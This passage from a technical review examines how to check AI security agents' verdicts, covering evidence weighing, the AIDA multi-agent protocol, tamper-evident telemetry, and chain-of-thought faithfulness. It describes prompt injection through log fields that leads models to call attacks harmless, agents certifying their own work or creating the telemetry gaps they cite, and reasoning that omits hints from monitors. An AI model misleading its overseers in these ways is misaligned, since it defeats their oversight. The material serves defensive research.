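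The missing run in the scheduler's history helps distinguish a theft from a real backup. Suppose the run would be missing in 98 per cent of thefts but in only 2 per cent of real backups, because the scheduler sometimes fails to log a run. Its absence would then multiply the odds of theft by 49. If a backup had seemed 20 times as likely as a theft beforehand, theft would now be about two and a half times as likely as a backup. These numbers are invented, and few organisations could estimate them well, but a rough ratio is enough to choose the next query. A second such record justifies multiplying the odds again only if a single fault could not have affected both records.

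A checker can also look for other evidence that should exist if the verdict were true. A real backup of the finance server would read the folders it normally covers, add an entry to the backup catalogue, and transfer about as much data as on earlier Tuesdays. If the usual volume is 210 gigabytes, a 38-gigabyte transfer needs another explanation.

The same test works on system failures. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) traces a failure in a telecom system where several components looked abnormal. Two databases had brief spikes in connections soon after 04:00, but the service didn't degrade until 04:19, so the spikes were too early to explain it. A physical machine had high processor use, but that would have slowed both programs running on it, and only one was slow. That program's own processor use had been extreme since 04:19, so the fault lay there and the machine's high load was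 a side effect.

### Deciding whether the search was complete

A verdict can contain only true claims and still omit a record that overturns it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) finds that omissions are the hardest errors to detect in a chain of reasoning, for both human readers and models. An omission leaves no faulty statement for the reader to notice, so comparing the sources searched with a list written beforehand is a better test than asking "is anything missing?"

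*DataTrace* shows how a program can make this comparison. In one of its cases, a dashboard reports daily revenue of $124 million when the right figure is $127 million, because a table supplied the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents correctly blame the table. One inspected the rates and the payments that depend on them, while the other read little more than the dashboard figure and a build log. If $V$ is the set of items an agent inspected and $\pi^*$ the set needed to support the diagnosis, the benchmark scores coverage as

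$$\frac{|V \cap \pi^*|}{|\pi^*|}.$$

The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 1/3. A correct answer with coverage below one half counts as a lucky guess. On average, seven commercial models found the right cause 48 per cent of the time, and 18 per cent of a model's right answers counted as lucky guesses.

The finance-server agent consulted two of the five sources in the table of claims, the login history and the endpoint records. Its coverage is 0.4, so its verdict would count as a guess even if it had been right. The score depends on a complete list of required items. *DataTrace* has one because its designers planted the fault, but a company has to write its own list for each kind of alert and may leave something out. The score also doesn't measure whether the agent read the records correctly.

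If the evidence doesn't settle a claim, the verdict should be "unknown". *LLM-as-an-Improver* allows three results for each claim (satisfied, violated and unknown), and its program changes "satisfied" or "violated" to "unknown" if the model cites no valid evidence. Offering the option is not enough, though. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that model judges often pick a side when the evidence is mixed, even though their instructions allow them not to. It recommends that a separate component decide whether a judge's answer is strong enough to act on. A security alert with an "unknown" verdict should stay open.

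The list of sources must also include some that the agent doesn't write. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), summarising work by Zhao and colleagues, notes that a record written only by the party under audit cannot show that nothing was left out. An agent's log can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it.

### The AIDA protocol

The AIDA system of Tsegai and colleagues puts several of these tests into a fixed procedure. Its parts share a ledger to which they can add entries but in which they can't change or delete any. An investigation runs as follows:

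1. A model called the Strategist reads the alert and requests searches, up to five in a round. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs them and records whether each one found records, found nothing or failed.
2. The Strategist commits to a thesis, which is a proposed verdict with the ledger entries that support it and a confidence between 0 and 1. If it has used up its searches, it must commit on the evidence it has.
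3. A second model role, the Adversary, receives the alert, the thesis and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It checks that the facts in the thesis appear in the ledger. It then records any evidence that contradicts the thesis, or names missing evidence that could change it.
4. The Judge weighs the thesis and the challenge against the evidence. It either gives the final verdict or orders another round and names what to look for. In the third round it must decide.

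The committed thesis gives the Adversary a fixed claim to challenge. The Adversary works in a separate context because agents that reviewed their own verdicts had introduced more errors than they corrected. The ledger keeps replaced theses and failed searches so that an analyst can later see how the verdict changed.

The Judge also applies a stricter standard to dismissals. It requires concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert, but a search that finds nothing is not enough to dismiss one. Dismissal requires either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.

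In one of the published investigations, a user logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from a single internal address. The Strategist took this for an automated attack and committed to escalating it with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected that the ledger held no failed logins and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge agreed and dismissed the alert, which was indeed harmless.

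AIDA could not have settled the finance-server case so easily, because its tools in the test searched only alerts, security events and an inventory of machines. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts remain ambiguous without account roles, the purpose of a machine, approved maintenance or change records, and that AIDA would need additional tools to get this information. The Adversary could have asked which account runs the backup, but the Executor would have had no tool to find the answer.

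The prompt that Tsegai and colleagues gave the Judge is also looser than the standard they describe. It allows an alert to be dismissed if the alert itself shows no sign of attack tools, reconnaissance or anomalous behaviour. This works for a web scan, which leaves odd requests in the log, but an attacker who logs in with a stolen password may leave very little unusual in the login record apart from the time.

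### How well AIDA worked

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1 per cent. The best of the five earlier designs had missed 40.4 per cent. AIDA sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, and its scores imply that 218 of these were attacks and 12 were false alarms. Its F1 score was therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 218}{2 \times 218 + 12 + 7} = 0.958.$$

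Most of the 18.4 per cent is necessary work, since attacks made up 18 per cent of the sample. The 12 false alarms are about 1.2 per cent of the harmless alerts. At that rate, 20,000 harmless alerts a day would produce about 235 needless cases.

On average, AIDA used 33,942 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.109 per alert. The same 20,000 alerts would cost nearly $2,200 a day and take about 70 hours to process one at a time, so at least three investigations would have to run at once to keep up. The simplest earlier design used 5,075 tokens and cost $0.016 per alert.

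The results don't support crediting the debate between the models for the fall in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, always on harmless alerts that the Strategist wanted to escalate. This reduced false alarms but didn't catch any attacks the Strategist had missed. The option of another round didn't contribute either, because every investigation with GPT-4.1 ended in the first round.

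Tsegai and colleagues then removed one role at a time on a smaller sample of 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks. Their published scores imply these counts:

| Version | Missed attacks (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 | 0.917 |
| No Judge (the Adversary decides) | 3 | 9 | 14,589 | 0.895 |
| No Adversary | 2 | 4 | 15,383 | 0.946 |
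| Full AIDA | 4 | 1 | 36,988 | 0.952 |

Removing the Judge had the clearest effect, lowering F1 from 0.952 to 0.895, a statistically significant drop. A model whose task is to find fault with a verdict apparently makes a poor final judge of it. The Adversary's own contribution was not statistically significant, although including it more than doubled the number of tokens.

The Strategist alone missed four attacks, the same number as the full system, so most of the reduction in missed attacks probably comes from how AIDA investigates. It typically made 4.79 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one, whereas the earlier designs searched about equally before both. AIDA retrieved at least one record before its final decision on every attack alert. The Strategist's instructions also describe dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and state that a search that returns nothing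 is not evidence that an alert is harmless.

Those instructions may fit this test unusually well. They tell the Strategist that an alert's own contents may be the only signal during reconnaissance and scanning, and nearly all the attack alerts were for reconnaissance or scanning. The researchers also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. AIDA still did slightly worse than the two-rule filter described earlier, which would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms.

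Results from a second scenario with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft, are somewhat reassuring. Under the same instructions, AIDA reached an F1 score of 0.927 on 337 alerts and missed one of about 20 attacks. In the missed attack, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long sweep of guesses. It found nothing except the original alert, and the Adversary and the Judge accepted the incomplete evidence. The roles reasoned separately but relied on the same search, and the Adversary could not run its own.

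### Three kinds of automated checker

An organisation can automate a check with fixed rules, a second model, or a program that extracts evidence from telemetry before any model reasons about it. Each method catches some kinds of error well but misses nearly all errors of other kinds.

| Checker | Can catch | Cannot reliably catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Wrong values, times and accounts, missing citations, sources the agent skipped | Misreadings of accurate records, and cases the rules' authors did not foresee |
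| Second model | Conclusions that don't follow, unsupported statements in prose | Errors that both models share, evidence that nobody retrieved, and claims it accepts out of deference |
| Evidence extraction by code | Abnormal components that the agent never examined | Signals that its detectors miss, and wrong choices among the evidence it extracts |

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute, and its result doesn't depend on how fluent an explanation is. But it tests only the conditions its author wrote. The rule "accept the backup explanation if the schedule lists a backup that night" would have passed the finance-server verdict. *PRIME* states this limit for its authorisation step, which compares recorded evidence with the program of requirements but does not test whether either is correct.

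Someone also has to decide which claims a rule can settle. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) argues from about 22,000 labels from four models that models can't decide this reliably. Under his alternative, unanimous agreement between models only makes a claim a candidate for a rule. A program then tests the proposed rule, for example by checking that it reads only fields the agent cannot write and that rewording doesn't change its result.

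A second model can assess claims that fixed rules can't, such as "this pattern looks like routine maintenance". Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had several models look for them. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One such review and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model had no advantage over the original. This is one researcher's experiment, some of its session records are unverified, and none of the material was telemetry.

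Different models often make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often. A model used as a judge also overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. The study tested older models on examination questions, but there is no obvious reason to expect newer models to share fewer mistakes when they interpret an ambiguous log.

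Adding judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine model judges, which makes them equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Grading the Graders* (2026) therefore treats another model's answer as external but not independent evidence. If three models agree that the 02:40 login was a backup, one line in the scheduler's history can still show that they are wrong.

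A second model may also defer to the agent that made the recommendation. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that agents coordinating others still acted on a risky response in 72.0 per cent of the cases where another agent had contradicted it. Hiding the first agent's name and reasoning removes some of the cues for deference. AIDA hides the Strategist's reasoning from the Adversary but shows its confidence, and nobody has tested whether the Adversary challenges a thesis marked 0.95 less strongly than one marked 0.55.

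The opposite mistake is to let the second model overrule the first too easily. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) finds that how often a reviewer corrects wrong decisions, and how often it changes right ones to wrong ones, vary widely with the model and the subject. Giving the reviewer an explicit list of actions to choose from stopped one of two models from changing right decisions, but it also kept that model from making useful corrections. An organisation would have to measure both rates on its own cases before letting a reviewer overrule the first model.

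A second model can help check a claim without having the authority to decide the verdict. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), models suggest tests and examine the evidence, but ordinary code computes every verdict. The system reports a failed or unavailable check as "not verified". A model's persuasive argument therefore isn't enough to pass a claim, although a badly chosen test can still pass.

Wang and colleagues' EviRCA system starts the investigation with code. A program works out how each measurement in a cloud system normally behaves over a day, then looks for lasting departures from that pattern. It uses different tests for steady measurements and for ones that usually sit near zero. It does the same for request traces and logs, and records each abnormality on an "evidence card" with the component, the starting time and some possible reasons. If several programs on one machine slow down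 together, it adds a card for the machine. A model then looks for the cause, using the cards and a few read-only tools. It can't write code or search the raw data freely.

On the OpenRCA incidents, EviRCA got every requested detail right in 43.9 per cent of cases with one model and 40.6 per cent with another. Earlier methods using the same two models reached at most 15.2 per cent, and the benchmark's own agent used 15 to 26 times as many tokens as EviRCA. Under OpenRCA's simplified setup, EviRCA was given the possible components, the possible reasons and the number of faults in advance. Someone also has to describe each new system's layout to EviRCA before it can work there.

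Wang and colleagues designed EviRCA to make diagnoses, but its first stage would also be useful for checking another agent's diagnosis. The agent being checked doesn't choose which cards the program produces, so the cards are closer to independent evidence than anything in the agent's own trace. In the slow-release case, a card might show that calls to the bank slowed at 13:55, before the new version was in use. A checker could then reject any verdict that the release was at fault if it didn't explain that card.

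A model can misread good cards. When EviRCA failed on cases with a single fault, the program had left out the faulty component only 22.5 per cent of the time. In most of the other failures, the model had the evidence but chose wrongly, often by blaming a component further down the chain with a more obvious symptom. When at least one of the two models got a case wrong, both did 81 to 87 per cent of the time, so using one to check the other would have caught few of these errors.

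Faults that the program misses are harder to notice, because a faulty component without a card looks the same as a healthy one. In the online-market system, EviRCA often failed on network faults, and in 89.6 per cent of those failures no card named the faulty component. A checker that relied on the cards would have found no evidence against a wrong diagnosis in those cases.

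## Can the telemetry itself be trusted?

A faulty component that produces no evidence card looks the same as a healthy one, and all telemetry has a version of this problem. In the finance-server case, the checker rejects the backup explanation because the scheduler's run history shows no run after 01:15. If the scheduler had stopped writing to its log at 01:20, the history would omit a backup that the administrator started at 02:40. The checker would then reach a false conclusion even though it had queried the right source and read it correctly.

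Researchers who build investigation systems often assume that the records are sound. *SoK* (2026) reviews research on detecting intrusions from the records of individual machines and finds that these systems make strong assumptions about trust in their evidence, if they address it at all. For example, the system in *LODESTONE* (2026), which links recorded events to published intelligence on attacks, assumes that the logs are untampered and that the operating system's core and its auditing software can be trusted. Those assumptions are reasonable in a study focused on another question, but a company that lets an agent close alerts needs to know when they hold.

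### Four ways a faithful check can be wrong

| Problem | How it could arise on the finance server | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor was not running | The endpoint sensor crashed at 02:50 and recorded no program that started later | A regular status signal that stops at 02:50 |
| The record is stale | The asset inventory still lists a storage account that the company gave up in March | The date when someone last confirmed the entry |
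| Someone deleted the record | An intruder removed the log entries for a second program | Numbered entries with some numbers missing |
| An outsider influenced the content | The login record shows a familiar laptop name, but the connecting machine supplied that name itself | A label showing which fields came from the visitor |

A sensor can also work perfectly and still not record the relevant fact. In one of *LODESTONE*'s examples, the log shows that a program wrote to a text file but can't show that it wrote a Bitcoin address there. Similarly, the finance server's traffic record shows that 38 gigabytes left but not which files they contained.

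*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses the term "source health" for whether a source was operating reliably during the period in question, with no known outages or gaps. A healthy source can still contain false information. For example, a login service that is working properly will record a false laptop name if it is given one.

A missing record doesn't prove tampering. *SoK* notes that even secure logging can lose an event before the system commits it to the log.

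### Telling "nothing happened" from "nothing was recorded"

How much an empty search proves depends on how likely the source was to record the event. Let $A$ be the suspected activity and $c$ the probability that the search would have found a record of it if it had happened. If we ignore false records, an empty result is certain when $A$ didn't happen and has probability $1-c$ when it did. Bayes' rule then gives

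$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{empty})}{P(\text{not } A \mid \text{empty})} = (1-c) \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}.$$

If $c = 0.99$, an empty search divides the odds that the activity occurred by 100. If $c = 0.5$, it only halves them, and if the sensor is off, an empty search leaves the odds unchanged. The agents that dismissed alerts after empty searches had no estimate of $c$.

An estimate of $c$ from ordinary weeks can also be too high during an attack. An intruder can lower $c$ by stopping the sensor, so a source that normally captures 99 per cent of events may capture a much smaller share of the intruder's actions.

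Most organisations could not calculate $c$, but they can attach the facts it depends on to every search result. The first is coverage, which means the machines and kinds of event the source monitors and whether it ran throughout the period. If the endpoint sensor stopped at 02:50, a search up to 03:30 should return "nothing found before 02:50, unknown afterwards".

Telemetry records can arrive late. Suppose endpoint records take up to 15 minutes to reach the central store. If the agent searches at 02:55 for programs started since 02:40, it may find none, while the same search at 03:15 finds several. Each result should therefore include the time up to which the source is complete, as well as the times of the events.

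Clocks on different machines may disagree too. In the slow-release case, suppose a request trace puts the first slow payment at 13:59, and the release log puts the first use of the new version at 14:00. If the two clocks can differ by two minutes, the records don't show which came first.

The result should also show which system wrote the record and where each field came from. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an agent that investigates activity on a decoy storage area in Amazon's cloud. The paper notes that Amazon's activity log lists each action under the credential used, which may be a temporary one instead of the lasting account behind it. A search on one temporary credential can return nothing even though the same person was active under another.

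### Agent-Native Telemetry

He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, propose building coverage and provenance into the telemetry itself. Their design, published in August 2026, replaces most log text with compact records of four types:

- A transition records a change of state, such as a payment service going from ready to degraded.
- An observation records a measurement or health check at one moment.
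- A relation records a link between components that appears, changes or disappears.
- A state checkpoint is a snapshot of current states, with the latest sequence number and a count of dropped records.

Long free text, such as an error trace or the body of a web request, goes into a separate store. The main record contains only a reference to the text and its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone changes the text.

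The design protects the records in four steps:

1. The software that produces the records numbers them consecutively, groups them into batches and signs each batch. Every batch includes the hash of the one before it.
2. A collector checks the signature, the numbering and the link to the previous batch, then adds the new batch to the ledger.
3. At intervals, the collector sends a signed note of the highest number so far to separate storage.
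4. When an agent queries a period, a program verifies that part of the ledger again and reports its status as complete, truncated, tampered or gap.

Suppose the finance server's records run from 8,101 to 8,140 and resume at 8,161. The missing 20 numbers produce the status "gap". If an intruder deletes everything after 8,140, the remaining numbers have no break, but a separately stored note that the ledger had reached 8,200 produces the status "truncated". He and Yu acknowledge that an intruder who deletes only the records written since the latest note can escape detection.

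These checks support what He and Yu call a verified negative. If a query's status is complete and it returns no results, then trusted instrumentation observed and accepted no matching event in that period. The verifier has established that no accepted record is missing from the range, and the query examines every record there, so a matching record would have appeared.

The words "observed and accepted" limit the theorem to the contents of the ledger. He and Yu define every guarantee relative to an observation profile,

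$$\Omega = (\mathcal{P}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{C}, \Delta_{\text{clk}}),$$

which lists the authorised producers, the record formats, the known blind spots, the methods for linking records across systems, and the largest possible disagreement between clocks. A blind spot that nobody knows about won't be on the list. The guarantee also excludes compromised machines, stolen signing keys and events that an application never passes to the recording software. An intruder with administrator rights on the finance server might control the software that signs its records, so the design protects records better in storage than on the machine under attack.

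He and Yu tested the design on two sample applications with 120 injected incidents, and ran separate tests of the ledger:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 500 alterations of stored records | The verifier detected all 500 |
| 30 trials with data lost in the network | 28 reported as "gap", two as "truncated" |
| 60 queries about whether a healthy service had failed | The verifier correctly certified no failure in all 60, while agents using ordinary telemetry wrongly blamed the service 26.7% of the time |
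| Diagnosis of the 120 incidents by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | F1 of 0.953, against 0.867 with standard structured logs |

The first result is the least surprising, because the cryptography should expose any such change unless the program has a bug. The second is more useful here because the verifier never reported a period with lost data as complete.

The improvement in diagnosis is harder to credit to verified coverage, because the best setup also gave the agent a dependency map and a list of failing health checks. A plainer version with the same underlying records scored 0.902. The researchers, He and Yu, were also testing their own system, with models from 2024.

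Adoption would take considerable work, because developers would have to change their software to produce the new records. The online shop could do this for its payment service but probably not for the bank's systems. A partial measure that takes less work is to compare the number of events each source sends with the number that arrive, and raise an alert when a normally busy source goes quiet. The reasons for such monitoring include tampering as well as broken sensors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, list tampering with telemetry among the threats that operators of these applications should watch for.

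### Text from outsiders

A complete and unaltered log can still mislead an agent because outsiders supply some of its text. Manivannan and Alharthi call cloud telemetry "partly adversary authored" because the provider accurately records some values that the requester chose. The provider is right to record them, but they become dangerous when a language model reads them alongside its instructions and can't reliably tell the two apart.

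Experiments have shown that manipulated telemetry can mislead AI models. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, studied how it can subvert agents that run IT operations. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found that text in logs could lead a model to call an attack harmless, leave it out of a summary or recommend no action.

Pandey and Bhujang also measured several defences. They gave GPT-4o mini, an older model, three tasks on synthetic logs: labelling events, summarising them and recommending a response. Each combination of task, defence and manipulation included 120 malicious logs.

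| Defence | Average success of the manipulation |
|---|---|
| None | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 17.3% |
| Marked fields, with a filter that removes suspicious text | 13.2% |
| Marked fields, with answers restricted to a fixed set | 11.8% |

Marking the fields to separate data from instructions stopped about a third of the successful attacks. The last two defences each built on this marking separately, and the difference between their results is small enough to be due to chance.

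These averages understate the worst results because they cover four kinds of manipulation, one of which never worked and another rarely. The most successful kind affected 96 per cent of summaries with no defence and 38 per cent with restricted answers. On the labelling task, restricting the answers seems to have made one kind more successful: it worked 33 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the fields were only marked. A fixed set of answers keeps stray text out of the output, but the model still reads the outsider's text before answering.

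The agents in this test couldn't run searches or take actions. Pandey and Bhujang expect agents with tools to be more exposed.

The design by He and Yu keeps most free text away from the agent unless the agent asks for it. They tried to mislead Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50 times in each setup, and succeeded 39 times with plain text logs, 31 times with standard structured logs, and never with either version of their own system. However, the agent never opened the free text in 48 of the 50 trials of each version, so this result mostly shows that text can't mislead a model that doesn't read it. Only the other two trials of each version tested the markers around the text. An investigator sometimes needs that text, for instance when an error message is the only record of why a payment failed.

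Another approach is to clean and sort the structured fields before the model sees them. Manivannan and Alharthi divide them into values that the cloud provider derived and values that the client supplied. Their system links events using only the provider's values. They also specify that a program should shorten, escape and mark the client's values before passing them to the model, but their prototype doesn't do this, so the effect of this step is untested.

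Provenance labels help only if outsiders can't forge them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an earlier study in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to have the program that runs the agent match each result to the call that requested it, instead of relying on claims of provenance inside a tool's output.

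Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite the specific fields behind any judgement that an event is harmless. They would also bar it from recommending inaction without explicit evidence that a program can check. The rule would be stronger if at least one cited field had to come from the company's own measurements, so that text written by an outsider could never be enough to justify closing an alert.

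The remaining defence is to compare sources that no single party could alter together. According to *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, separate sources are not necessarily independent, because independence depends on who controls each one, how each is authenticated and protected, and whether the same failure could affect both.

Shared failures can remove most of the benefit of a second source. Suppose two sources each miss 5 per cent of events. If their failures are independent, only 0.25 per cent of events will be missed by both. But if four of those five percentage points come from a collector they share, about 4 per cent will be missed by both, which is little better than using one source.

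For the 38-gigabyte transfer, the company's firewall log and the storage provider's own record are good sources to compare, because an intruder on the finance server controls neither. Comparing two dashboards that read from the same log store would be a poor check. The argument for cross-checking is sound, but researchers still need to measure how it affects manipulated agents.

### Who should control the evidence?

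An agent with permission to act may also be able to change the records that others use to judge its actions. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that an agent must not control the evidence for its own actions. He gives the example of a coding agent that writes a fix, generates the tests, summarises the results and certifies that they are sufficient. He calls the outcome "a polished form of self-attestation". Even if the agent is honest, misunderstanding the original fault can make both the fix and the tests wrong.

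The same thing can happen if the agent isolates the finance server and then reports that the suspicious activity has stopped. Cutting every network connection may also have stopped the endpoint sensor from sending its records. If so, the agent caused the gap in telemetry that it cites as proof of success.

Dykstra's first remedy is a different kind of evidence. For the coding agent, this might be tests that existed before the fix and that the agent could not edit. For the finance server, it might be the firewall log, which would show whether traffic stopped.

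His second remedy is to separate the processes. The agent that proposes a change shouldn't control the approval policy, the logging settings or the test that decides whether the change worked. Shah and Kathrotia apply the same principle to audit records of the agent's own activity. Because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, they have the surrounding program write each record to a store the agent can't modify. They note that an attacker could still steer the agent onto an unlogged channel or flood the log with events.

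Dykstra also recommends adversarial review, in which an independently governed person or system tries to refute the claim. He warns that two models with the same prompts, tools and data provide redundancy without real separation. The attack AIDA missed in the second scenario is an example.

Dykstra argues the point without testing it, but research on root cause analysis gives it some support. Wang and colleagues observe that many diagnosing agents choose which evidence to inspect and often write the code that extracts it. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) identifies this as the weak point of existing systems. It adds that when extraction is part of an agent's reasoning, researchers can't hold the evidence fixed while they vary the reasoning. Similarly, unless a company keeps the evidence separate, it can't easily tell whether an agent reached a wrong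 verdict because it lacked the right record or because it misread it.

### When there is only one source

A practical objection to Dykstra's first remedy is that many organisations have only one source for a given fact. The finance company's remote-access service may be the only system that records which device logged in at 02:40. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that at least one trustworthy telemetry path survives an attack. A company with only one path would therefore have to assume that this path is trustworthy, which is what it needs to check.

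The objection is much weaker against separating the processes, which requires no second source. The company can deny the agent permission to edit the login records or change how the service writes them, and it can send a copy to a store that another team controls. These measures protect the records from the agent, but they don't help if the service recorded the wrong device.

Even when only one source records a fact directly, other systems may record its consequences. If the administrator was working from home, there may be emails from the same session or an entry in the building's access system showing that she left at 18:00. Neither proves who logged in, but an intruder would have trouble making both consistent with the login. The simplest second source may be a phone call to the administrator, on a number the company already had.

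When none of this is available, Dykstra recommends narrowing the agent's authority as evidence becomes scarcer, recording what remains unknown, and making someone responsible for it. He adds that an unknown may be acceptable during an emergency but not in the long term. The company might therefore block the server's outbound traffic for an hour based on one login record, but keep the alert open until someone confirms who logged in.

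If most facts have only one source, always requiring two would send most alerts to people. It makes more sense to require a second source only when the verdict would close an alert and its only support is a record that the suspected intruder could have influenced.

Dykstra also proposes a test of whether such rules work. An auditor deliberately makes a change, such as removing a telemetry source, and measures how long the system takes to detect that its earlier evidence is no longer valid. He calls this delay "invalidation latency". If the company switched off the finance server's endpoint sensor during a drill and the agent kept closing alerts for 40 minutes, the company would need to review every dismissal from that period that relied on the sensor.

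## Does the agent's stated reasoning show why it reached its verdict?

When there isn't enough telemetry to assess the agent's verdict, a checker may turn to its stated reasoning, which is only partly reliable. Experiments suggest that a model usually writes down the steps it has to work through at length, but often leaves out facts that merely influenced its judgement.

### Reasoning, explanation and evidence

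Besides the evidence trace, an agent leaves two accounts in its own words: the reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, and the explanation, which it writes afterwards for the reader. In the finance-server case, the reasoning trace might include "I can't see which account runs the backup, but the schedule fits". In the explanation, the agent might write only that the activity matches the weekly backup, so the reader would not learn of its doubt.

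Omissions like this are common in experiments. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. The models acknowledged the hint in their answers about a third of the time and in their reasoning traces nearly nine times in ten. They acknowledged it only in the trace in 55.4 per cent of cases, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent.

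Users of a commercial model always see the explanation, and they can keep the evidence trace if the tool calls run through their own systems. But the model's developer decides whether they see the reasoning trace, a summary of it, or neither. A summary is less reliable for checking than the full trace because it may omit the doubt about the backup account. A company that runs an open-weight model itself can keep all the text.

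Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that showing reasoning to users may push developers to train that reasoning to look safe, which could make it less informative. They don't recommend for or against showing it.

### Planting a hint

A reasoning trace is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't simply read this from the model's internal computation, so they create cases in which they know one cause of the answer. They ask a question with and without a hint, look for cases where the hint changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

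Anthropic ran a version of this test on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and reported it in the system card, which covers the model's safety tests. According to *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions it had failed to solve, each with a clue to the answer. One kind of clue was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Another was code that appeared to be the question's grading program. The model's reasoning was faithful 60 per cent of the time with the first kind and never with the second. METR found that such results were sensitive to small changes in how the clue was presented.

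*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) as an earlier demonstration that a hint can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

The multiple-choice version has a flaw, because a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right the second time by guessing. METR ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 hard science questions without any clue. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included a clue, the test would have counted those 16 answers as unfaithful for not mentioning it, even though it played no part. Anthropic's later work corrects for guessing but assumes the model is equally likely to pick any option, when it may already have ruled out two. *Learning to Be Monitored*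 (2026) likewise notes that, in tests of this kind generally, giving the expected answer doesn't prove that the clue caused it.

The test also leaves most cases unexplained. According to *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76 per cent of instances, often without mentioning the cue. Leaving out the cue may be harmless in an examination, but if an agent's reasoning in an investigation doesn't mention a contrary record, a checker can't tell whether the agent weighed it or overlooked it.

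Researchers disagree about what an omission from a model's stated reasoning proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, because its internal computation shouldn't be expected to translate neatly into a step-by-step story. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to treating chains of thought as a way to interpret the model, which it estimates is done in almost a quarter of recent papers that use them and in 38 per cent of such papers in medical AI. The two positions are compatible, since a trace can be a reasonable summary and still mislead someone who takes it for a full explanation. The omissions that matter to a checker are the ones that would have changed the decision.

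### Tasks that need written reasoning

The hints in Anthropic's test were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model has to write down some of its work when a task requires a long enough series of steps that each depend on the last. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all leading models, pass information through a fixed number of layers before producing the next piece of text. A transformer can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down and reading it again. People can usually read this text because models learn from human writing.

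Even on a hard task, a model may leave some of its reasoning out of the text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning without needing to, but you can't rely on them to do so.

METR tested the argument with 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some gave the answer directly, while others required the model to solve a puzzle or do arithmetic first. To prevent lucky guesses, the researchers used competition math problems with whole-number answers and kept only those the model had failed in all ten attempts. They also measured how often the model could decode each clue without written reasoning.

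The results depended heavily on how faithfulness was defined. The reasoning was unreliable, even for hard clues, under a strict definition that requires the model to acknowledge the clue. A relaxed definition also accepts a trace that shows every major step from clue to answer, whatever the model calls the clue. The researchers examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, and only three plausibly failed the relaxed definition.

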